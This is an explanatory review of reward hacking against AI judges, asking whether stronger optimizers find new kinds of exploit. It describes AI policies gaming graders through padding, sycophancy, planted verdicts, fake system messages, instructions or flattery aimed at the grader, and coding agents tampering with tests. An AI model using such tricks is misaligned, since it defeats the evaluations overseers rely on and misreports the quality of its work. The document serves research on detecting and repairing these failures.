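# Whether the ways of exploiting AI judges stay few or multiply as optimizers get stronger

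## What judges, exploits and optimizers are, and what is in dispute

Developers of AI systems often use one model to grade another. The grades may decide which of several answers a user sees, or serve as reward in training, so that the graded model learns to produce more of whatever earned high grades. A *judge* is any learned model used in either way, and the *policy* is the model being optimized. An *exploit* is an output, or a habit of producing outputs, that the judge scores well above its true quality. Researchers usually call the wider phenomenon reward hacking.

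Some exploits are well known, such as padding an answer or flattering the user, and people who build judges tend to fix them one at a time. It is still unsettled whether stronger optimization leads to the same few kinds of exploit or to new kinds, and whether fixing them one at a time is sensible depends on the answer.

### The kinds of judge

A *reward model* scores a response with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one, and it learns to score that one higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness of this design as compression, because one number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and everything else the annotators cared about. The score can then depend on features that are easy to learn, such as an authoritative tone, instead of the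 rest. If an AI model supplied the labels, the reward model also inherits that model's blind spots.

A *language model grader* is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these graders by what they read (one response, a pair, or a longer list) and what they return (scores, a ranking, or a selection). Their verdicts can depend on factors unrelated to quality. Swapping the order of two candidates can change the winner, so a common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and call a tie if the results conflict.

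With a *rubric verifier*, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a language model marks each one as met or unmet. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the weight of the good properties present plus the weight of the bad properties absent, divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric asks for a correct diagnosis (weight 5) and a dosage warning (weight 3), and penalizes alarmism (weight 2). A calm response with the right diagnosis and no warning earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the verifier credits a warning that the response doesn't quite give, the reward is 1.0.

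The problem remains even with an accurate verifier, because the rubric itself leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when training used a strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less factually correct and less concise.

An *answer checker* compares a response's final answer with a reference. The simplest checkers are fixed programs, chosen partly to avoid relying on learned judges. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, explains that rules were used on reasoning tasks because neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking. But rules cope badly with answers in unexpected formats, so many checkers are now language models, which tend to err towards accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. In one comparison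 on competition mathematics problems, cited in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. This leniency isn't universal (one reward model in the synthesis accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones), but where it exists, optimizers can exploit it. Even a perfect checker of final answers gives full reward to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

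### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the score a judge gives, and the *true reward* is the quality that score is meant to measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a robot that cleans just the attic (true value 1) above one that cleans the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never reverses the true order of two policies, so it is safe to optimize even though it is incomplete.

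Such safe cases are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every stochastic policy is allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless as a reward. So some exploit nearly always exists in principle. The theorem doesn't show whether a given optimizer will find one, or how many kinds exist.

### How optimization finds a judge's errors

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is *best-of-n sampling*. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger n makes finding a good response more likely, but also makes it easier to find a response that exploits the judge's errors.

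Suppose, for example, that one response in 200 is an exploit that the judge scores above every honest response. An exploit then wins about 2% of the time with n = 4, 8% with n = 16, and 72% with n = 256. Exploits win more often only because more responses are sampled, since the judge's error stays the same.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with real models. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

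*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. It samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, then repeats the process with the adjusted policy. Many set-ups add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts where the last one ended. An exploit that was rare at first can therefore become common, and variations on it can then become likely enough to be sampled.

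A popular method of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and lets the policy's responses to the same prompt serve as one another's yardstick. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of response i is

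Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a policy produces eight responses to a hard question, all of them wrong. If the judge gives each a reward of 0, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If one response instead exploits the judge and gets a 1, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. The update then pushes the policy strongly towards the exploit, just as it would towards a correct answer, because the formula contains only the judge's reward. If the exploit spreads until all eight responses use it and earn a 1, the advantages are zero again, and that prompt does nothing to reverse the change.

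GRPO therefore can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has produced it at least once. It also can't learn from a judge's purely random mistakes the way it learns from systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi, following earlier work, call a wrong acceptance exploitable when it depends on some property of the response and the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Four familiar families

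Short lists of exploits usually contain four *families*, or coarse classes.

A policy can exploit a judge that favors long answers. For example, when asked which year a treaty took effect, it writes five paragraphs of background, and the judge scores them above a one-line answer that is just as correct. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers in their experiments. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found length effects in all of them, though in different directions. An older model rewarded verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized it, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

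**Style.** Judges score the same content higher when it sounds more confident or is laid out more neatly. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding a phrase of uncertainty before the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The reward models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models.

In one example of **sycophancy**, a user says that a poem is the best thing they have ever written and asks for an opinion. The policy agrees, and the judge rates the agreement above honest criticism.

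**Injected instructions** are text in a response that is addressed to the judge and that the judge treats as part of its own instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which such text made a grader select a response the attacker chose.

Other lists of exploits differ. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups sycophancy and verbosity with self-praise, meaning claims in a response about its own merits. Self-praise could count as a fifth family or as part of style, and the choice changes the number of families.

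### The two positions

For that reason, the dispute makes sense only at a fixed level of detail, with one consistent rule for telling classes apart. The count then includes every distinct class that optimizers up to a given strength have found, even if someone has since repaired the judge against it.

The first position is that this count levels off. Past some strength, nearly all the new exploits that better optimizers find belong to classes already on the list. The second position is that the count keeps growing. However strong an optimizer is, some stronger one will find exploits that fit no class on the list.

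Mahmoud and colleagues come close to stating the first position when they write that training "simply produces more of the same." They sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited rubric criteria by the reason for the verifier's mistake, and the mix of reasons hardly changed during training.

Wang and colleagues lean the other way. In their account, as policies become more capable, they move from exploiting surface features to faking reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests or tools around it. Someone who counts each level as one kind of exploit could accept this account and still expect the list to stop at four. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unforeseen behaviour in machine learning, many of them involving loopholes that nobody had thought to close. These accounts give a similar impression of growth,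 but they were chosen because they surprised people, so they can't show whether new kinds of exploit are running out.

Gao and colleagues found smooth curves but warned against extrapolating them. Their models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and they thought stronger models might bring abrupt changes that break the trend. So if the number of exploits stays level across optimizers that are all of modest strength, this is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that exploits stay few.

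Three other questions are easy to confuse with this one.

How often exploits occur is a separate question from how many kinds there are. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as a strong one, but the types of error were the same and occurred in nearly the same proportions.

How elaborate an exploit is also doesn't determine whether it is a new kind, since even a crude trick can be the first of its kind. Adding invented subheadings and a fake summary to a padded answer takes more skill than padding alone, but it is still padding.

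*Harm* doesn't depend on the number of exploits either. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which about 94% of the policy's outputs became a single stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. These exploits were very simple, and one class was enough to ruin the policy, so a short list of exploits doesn't guarantee safety.

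### What hangs on the answer

If the list of exploits is short, *repairing* them one by one is a finite task. A repair is a change to the judge, its training data or its rules that stops a known exploit. For example, Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. Removing it reduced the length effect without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. The same method worked for expressions of uncertainty and for the position of an answer. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for sensitivity to particular models' styles, so a known exploit can still be hard to fix.

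Repairing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. Responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Runs without the penalty showed neither problem. Overconfidence was already a known fault of reward models, so the result does not show that the list of faults is growing. But even with a short list, a developer may have to watch for every fault at once and test each repair on the outputs of a policy trained against the repaired judge. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

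If the list keeps growing, this work never finishes, and developers would need defences that don't depend on knowing the exploit in advance. One option is to average several reward models in the hope that they err in different places. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Its own method leaves the reward model unchanged and instead selects pessimistically among best-of-n candidates.

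Another option is to detect when training has stopped helping and halt it. Mahmoud and colleagues built a signal for this by comparing the probabilities the policy assigns to a set of responses with and without the rubric. Within each of their four main runs, the signal's correlation with the reward from a panel of stronger judges was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The weak verifiers' reward was still at or near its maximum when training ended. Stopping on such a signal limits the damage without needing a list of exploits, but it gives up whatever further training might have achieved.

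## What counts as one class of exploit

Suppose two wrong answers fool the same judge. One claims in English to be correct, and the other makes the same claim in French. Someone compiling a list of exploits could count them as one exploit or two. Researchers use at least five different rules to decide, often without stating which rule they used.

### Five rules for grouping exploits

The easiest rule to apply is *same surface feature*, which groups exploits that look alike. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used it in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to classify wrong answers that fool judges of mathematics. Their program assigns a response to a pattern, such as random characters or look-alike letters, only if the pattern dominates the response. Its labels matched all 6,123 labels in an existing collection and those of human annotators on all 150 responses they checked, so counts made this way are easy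 to reproduce.

But exploits that look alike can have very different effects on a judge. A judge's acceptance rate for a single string differed from the average for its pattern by as much as 67 percentage points. The program also needs an order of precedence for exploits that fit two patterns, such as a verdict wrapped in web-page markup, which it counts as markup. And a policy can produce new surface forms endlessly by translating or reformatting old ones, so under this rule the list of classes would grow even if the policy found nothing substantively new.

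Wang and colleagues describe four levels that follow a different rule, *same point of attack*. Padding and flattery belong together because both act on surface features, whereas rewriting a test acts on the environment. This grouping helps decide who has to fix the problem, since retraining the judge won't protect a test file. But a system has a limited number of parts, so this rule almost guarantees a short list. The list grows mainly when developers give the policy something new to act on. An agent that gains access to the test files can tamper with them, even if it has become no better at searching for exploits.

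Under the rule of *same cause*, two exploits belong together if the same fault in the judge makes both succeed. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, offer a way to look for such faults in reward models. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers h and computes its score as r = w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of exploit, Liu and colleagues collected pairs in which the model had preferred a hacked response to a good one. They averaged the difference in h across the pairs, which gave a direction associated with that exploit. Then they edited the weights:

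w_new = w − αPw,

where P projects onto the space spanned by the chosen directions and α sets the strength of the edit.

If an edit aimed at one exploit also protects against another, the two plausibly share a cause. Liu and colleagues took the directions for their edit only from examples in law, policy and compliance. Yet the edit raised the rate at which one reward model, RM-Mistral, preferred a good response to an off-topic one from 47.4% to 65.5%. In the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2-reward, that rate fell from 66.8% to 63.7%. So exploits that seem to share a cause in one judge may not in another. The directions can also partly overlap, so one has to decide how much overlap counts as a single cause.

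Classifying failures by cause can also remove items from a list of exploits. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates judgment bias from judgment error. A judge is biased if its verdict changes with something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, while the quality of the responses stays the same. It makes an error if it prefers a wrong square root because it can't do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues list only biases, while Liu and colleagues also include legal answers that omit a required step of reasoning, an omission a judge could miss simply through ignorance.

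The *same repair* rule, which is closest to the practical question, puts two exploits in one class if one change to the judge stops both. The change must leave the scores of honest responses nearly unchanged; otherwise, rejecting every response would count as one repair for all exploits. Even then, the number of classes depends on how broad a repair the developer thinks of. Many reports also lack the information needed to apply the rule, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, recommends that researchers state whether a behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

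Finally, two exploits may count as one class if they have the *same detector*, meaning that a detector trained on one also catches the other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measures this transfer by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random exploit a higher suspicion score than a random honest response, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but much less well to and from code gaming (satisfying a program's tests without solving the task), at 0.55 to 0.62.

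This rule has the advantage of measuring similarity by degree, but the result depends on the detector as well as the exploits. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a capable language model usually described an unfamiliar exploit correctly but did not classify it as manipulation. A smaller model reliably flagged the same exploit, but for false reasons. Neither result shows whether the exploit resembles the known ones.

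Fixed detectors may also miss exploits they were not built to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, warns that its detection rules may not capture new strategies from future models. A count of classes based on such rules can therefore level off while new kinds of exploit keep appearing.

### Why the published totals differ

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 exploits for TRACE, its benchmark of coding agent transcripts. Three other recent lists have about a quarter as many entries.

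| List | Entries | Larger groups | Subject | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 bias types | 4 | Irrelevant features that sway judges of general text | The researchers added biased features to existing examples |
| Liu and colleagues | 13 patterns | 5 | Flawed answers in law, policy, compliance and general tasks | A language model rewrote good answers to contain a chosen flaw; the general examples came from an older benchmark |
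| Lyu and colleagues | 14 answer patterns | None | Responses to mathematics problems that contain no real attempt | Two earlier studies supplied the patterns |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 54 exploits | 10, under 4 targets of attack | Exploits by coding agents | A coding agent wrote transcripts to illustrate each exploit |

Much of the difference between lists comes from how finely they divide exploits. TRACE has separate entries for too many comments, too many blank lines, overlong variable names and padded documentation. A list for general text might put all of these under length.

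The available exploits also depend on the domain. A coding agent can weaken a test or store expected results where the test will read them, but a policy that only submits a mathematical answer can't do either. Some of the 12 bias types are outside the policy's control. It can't choose whether the judge reads its response first or second, and it doesn't write the prompt that tells the judge which answer most people prefer.

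These totals count what researchers had thought of by the time they built each benchmark, not what optimizers discovered. Deshpande and colleagues wrote their taxonomy first and gave it to the agent that produced the transcripts. Liu and colleagues told a language model which flaw to introduce.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) comes closer to recording discoveries. Its researchers told agents to look for ways of passing the checks in 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work, and sorted the results afterwards. But one run can have several labels, each describing a different aspect of it. One describes what the agent manipulated, such as a timer or a score, and another how it presented an exploit as legitimate. Labels overlap in TRACE as well, where about 39% of instances have more than one. Adding up the labels in such a dataset therefore doesn't give the number of separate kinds of exploit.

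So the increase from 12 entries to 54 is not evidence that exploits multiply. Only growth with the same level of detail, tasks and judge would be. For example, if annotators using the same instructions sorted a weak policy's exploits into six kinds and a strong policy's into nine, that would count as growth, unless they reached nine only by splitting "length" into four.

### An attempt to merge the lists

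*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in all, under one set of six categories: style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also has six categories, but different ones. One covers agents that skip a required step and forge evidence that they completed it.

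The merger shows how much a common list depends on the people who draw it up. Quan and colleagues mapped all 54 TRACE exploits to just two of their categories. They put code padded with comments into evaluation gaming, together with altered tests, because of where TRACE had filed it, but they put padded prose from another dataset into style gaming. Where a run in a third dataset had several labels, they kept one, chosen by a fixed order of priority. These choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but different choices would produce different classes from the same data.

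Quan and colleagues also trained detectors on five sources and tested them on a sixth. Results improved for five of the six held-out sources, in one case from an AUC of 0.745 to 0.984. For the remaining source, AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions did almost perfectly on new multiple-choice questions (0.999) but no better than chance on open-ended responses (0.492). The two formats contain different mixtures of exploits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The results are still a reason to be careful with the same-detector rule, because a detector can fail to transfer just because the text has a different format or source.

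### Fourteen patterns, counted three ways

The list that Lyu and colleagues used is small enough to sort by hand. Each of its patterns is a response that makes no real attempt at the mathematics problem. Grouped by appearance, there are 14:

- only symbols
- random characters
- an opening phrase with no work or answer after it
- a short phrase repeated
- a verdict in look-alike letters
- a verdict in mathematical markup
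- a verdict in web-page markup
- a single verdict word
- a claim of correctness in another language
- an assertion of correctness that appeals to the writer's expertise
- an unsupported explanation of why the answer is correct
- text imitating a system message
- an instruction to the grader
- a grader's verdict planted in the answer

The items fall into three classes when grouped by what their text does. The first three contain nothing that could answer the question. The next eight only claim to be correct, in different words, languages or typefaces. The last three are written as if they came from someone with authority over the grade. The appeal to expertise could go in either of the last two classes, but there would still be three.

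The 14 patterns form one class if exploits are grouped by the repair that stops them. Language models usually put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a marked box, and none of the patterns includes a filled box. A developer could therefore block all 14 by rejecting every response without a filled box before the judge reads it. This would reject few correct responses. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses by hand and found five that were correct but had no box, which corresponds to about 0.3% of responses after weighting.

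When Lyu and colleagues tried a narrower repair, blocking only one pattern during training, the policy still exploited others. If we group exploits by the repair that stops them, we therefore get one class or many, depending on which repair the developer tries.

The number of exploits also depends on the judge. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly large judge, accepted a response made only of symbols on 84.7% of problems but no other pattern on more than 3.2%, so its list has essentially one entry under any rule. Another judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, so its list is practically empty.

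Now suppose the developer requires a filled box, and the policy responds by putting its claim of correctness inside the box. The claim might still work, because the judge in these experiments reads whatever the box contains. This is the same exploit as before if we classify exploits by what the text does or by the point of attack, and probably also if we classify them by the fault in the judge. It is a new exploit if we classify them by the repair that stops them, because the box requirement doesn't stop this one. The surface detectors wouldn't record it, since they treat any response with a filled box as an ordinary attempt.

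All the problems in the study had whole-number answers, so a stricter repair could require a whole number in the box. That would stop both the original patterns and the boxed version, making them one class again. (It would also make the learned judge unnecessary, because a simple program can compare two whole numbers.) Whether the boxed version counts as a new class therefore depends on which repair the developer tried first, and a good definition shouldn't depend on that alone.

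### Whether learning one exploit leads to others

The rules so far group exploits by the output, the judge or the defence. We could also group them by the policy. If a policy that learns some exploits then starts using others, the exploits may have something in common within the policy, however different their mechanisms are.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 exploit types. Each type had its own flawed checker, with a secure checker for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, then measured how often the models used the other 13.

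After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B succeeded on about 35% of the held-out cases when the prompt told them to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still succeeded on about 25%, while Qwen succeeded on less than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions, including replacing real functionality with a mock version, at which the two models had some success only after fine-tuning.

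The training and test types behave somewhat like one class for GPT-OSS but look mostly separate for Qwen 3 without the prompt. This separation may not hold for Qwen models in general. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat in an arithmetic game and were then tested on ordinary programming problems, where cheating works by a different mechanism. On these problems, one Qwen2.5 model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and a Qwen 3 model's rate reached 17%.

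The same-detector rule can also put two exploits in separate classes even though training a policy on one makes the other more common. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* reports that training a policy only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Yet detectors transferred poorly between these two exploits. A policy may generally learn to seek reward by any available route, while defenders still need a separate detector for each route.

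EleutherAI's test doesn't show whether optimizers invent new kinds of exploit. The researchers had built a flawed checker for each held-out exploit type, so these types were new only to the fine-tuned models. The results also counted some honest mistakes as exploits, because a buggy program could pass a checker that tested too little. This gave Qwen 3 4B, the weakest model in the test, a high score on one exploit type.

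### A testable meaning of "qualitatively new"

None of the five rules is enough by itself, but two of the ideas behind them can be combined. Relative to a given set of weaker optimizers, an exploit is *qualitatively new* if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It still succeeds after developers have repaired the judge against every exploit that the weaker optimizers found.
2. The behaviour of the weaker optimizers gave no basis for predicting it.

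The first condition alone is too weak, because a narrow repair leaves many variations that still work. The boxed claim of correctness would meet it, but the second condition excludes that claim because anyone who had seen the unboxed version and knew what the judge reads could have foreseen it. The second condition alone is also too weak, because it would count surprising outputs that existing repairs already stop.

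To apply the definition, researchers would keep the tasks, the judge and the policy's available actions fixed. They would run the weaker optimizers, collect their exploits, and repair the judge while checking that it still accepts honest responses. Before running the stronger optimizer, they would write down which exploits they expect. Afterwards they would check its high-scoring outputs against an independent measure of quality, since detectors built for the earlier exploits might miss new ones.

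To be useful, the forecasts have to describe an exploit specifically enough for someone to write a detector or a fix for it in advance. "The policy will fool the judge somehow" would always be right, but it is too vague to help with either.

Researchers also have to set how many responses they sample from the weaker optimizers. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 responses, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, but may not be zero. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting policy, or about one in 9,200, showed any of the 14 patterns. A sample of 4,000 would more likely than not have contained none of them, and these rare patterns would then have seemed unpredictable.

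A skilled forecaster will call fewer exploits new than an unskilled one, and a developer who makes broad repairs will find fewer new exploits than one who makes narrow repairs. The count still depends on the people involved, but the definition requires them to commit to their repairs and forecasts before seeing the result, so nobody can decide afterwards that a surprising exploit was an old one.

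### Two hard cases

A stronger optimizer might discover that a judge gives high scores to gibberish. This exploit seems very different from padding or flattery, and fixes for those would probably not stop it. It would count as qualitatively new if weaker optimizers had never produced anything similar, even in a large sample.

Meaningless strings would count only once, though, because one check for readable text would stop a great many of them. The detector that Lyu and colleagues used for random characters works roughly this way, comparing a response with a vocabulary of 10,316 words. Gibberish was already a known pattern in their setting, so a stronger policy that produced it would not have found a new class of exploit. Another unreadable exploit would count as a new class only if it got past such a check and had not been forecast.

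The definition covers only what can be predicted from the weaker optimizers' behaviour. Developers can also discover the weakness without any optimizer, by feeding random text to the judge, which is a good reason to test judges before training. If those tests counted as well, researchers would need to complete them before the stronger run, as with any other forecast.

*Flattery aimed at the grader* is harder to classify. A response might compliment the judge, rather than the user, on its fairness and get a higher score. This looks like ordinary flattery, but its point of attack is closer to that of an injected instruction because the text is addressed to the judge.

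It is unclear why flattering an AI judge works. A reward model might have learned to associate warm language with good answers, in which case flattering the judge and flattering the user exploit the same fault. A language model grader might instead respond to the compliment as if someone were speaking to it. Training the judge not to reward agreement with mistaken users could fix the first fault without fixing the second.

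Under the definition, whether flattering the grader counts as qualitatively new depends on the repairs and forecasts already made. A compliment would meet the first condition if developers had blocked only instructions to the grader, because it could still get through, but not if they had removed all text addressed to the grader. The second condition is harder to meet. A developer who had seen weaker policies flatter users and give graders instructions could easily predict that a stronger policy would flatter the grader, so the compliment would be a variation on known exploits. It could count as qualitatively new if weaker policies had never addressed the grader and nobody had forecast that a stronger one would.

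## What makes an optimizer stronger, and which exploits it can reach

Deciding whether an exploit is qualitatively new requires comparing a stronger optimizer with weaker ones, but an optimizer can be stronger in at least four ways. A developer can optimize the same policy harder for high scores, or replace it with one that writes and plans better. The policy can also have more to act on, such as a code editor as well as a text box, or have more information about the judge. Some researchers call several of these "optimization power", although they affect the number of exploit classes differently.

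### Optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a developer pushes a given policy towards high proxy reward. Samples and training steps are rough measures of it. Researchers often prefer to measure how far the policy has moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π₀(y) is the probability of a response y under the starting policy, π(y) is its probability under the optimized policy, and the average is over responses from the optimized policy. The unit is the nat. The policy has moved 1 nat if every response it now writes is about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start.

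For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 nats for n = 1,024. So drawing 64 times as many samples moves the policy only about three times as far. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives an upper bound rather than the exact distance. It is close when the policy almost never writes the same response twice, as with most long answers. It fails when there are few responses to choose from. If a policy has only two answers, each with a probability of one half, the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

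Best-of-n also can't make any kind of response more than n times as common as it already was, and this limit matters more for counting exploits. Suppose a policy produces one kind of exploit once in 1,000 responses and another once in 100,000. With n = 16, the samples include the first kind on about 1.6% of prompts and the second on about 0.016%. With n = 1,024, the figures are about 64% and 1%.

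More of this kind of pressure therefore uncovers rarer exploits, but only ones the starting policy could already produce. The number of exploit classes found can rise from five to six or from five to fifty, depending on how many rare classes there are, which can't be inferred from the KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning, which keeps updating the policy it samples from, has no such limit and moves the policy away from its starting point much faster. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting its reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. They therefore advised against using KL to compare different methods.

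### What the overoptimization curves measured

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are still the standard reference on pressure. They summarized the rise and fall of the gold score in two formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting policy is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how soon it turns down. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and is back at its starting level at 16 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimization against them did less harm.

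They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This surprised them because they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The larger policy did gain less from training, because it started out better. One explanation they offered is that this kind of training mostly reweights what the starting policy already does, and that a larger policy is only a more accurate model of the human examples it learned from. They also warned that two sizes were too few to rule out a trend.

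These curves are weak evidence of how many exploit classes there are, because the gold score is a single number that can fall the same way whether a policy repeats one exploit or alternates between twenty.

The shape of the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline, and might have made it worse, so length was probably not the only problem.

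Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K passes roughly ln M, more pressure brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. A hundredfold increase in data raises ln M by only 4.6, so it supports less than 5 more nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, this law explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the gold score. A distance of 6 nats can thus be mild pressure against one judge and excessive pressure against another.

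### Policy capability

*Policy capability* is what a policy can do at any level of pressure. The 2022 finding about it has held up less well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better of two new stories at each step, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold rating.

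When the training judge gave its verdict directly, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the largest policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of the run. This tendency for larger policies to peak earlier resembles what Gao and colleagues expected but did not find.

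Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their curves don't show why. They also plotted these peaks against training steps, whereas the 2022 comparison used KL, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The gold judge belonged to the same model family as the other models in the experiment, so human readers might not have noticed the same decline.

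The most direct reason to expect stronger optimizers to find more kinds of exploits, and not just find them sooner, is that a policy can't exploit a preference for text it is unable to write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added a bonus for one chosen feature to a judge's score, then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. When asked for each feature before training, the policy produced the favored words in 100% of trials, phrases of blessing in 98.7% and self-praise in 95%, but a strict output format in only 66%. During training, use of the format also grew more slowly, while in almost every other run, use of the exploit rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of its onset. A more capable policy would probably have had less trouble with the format.

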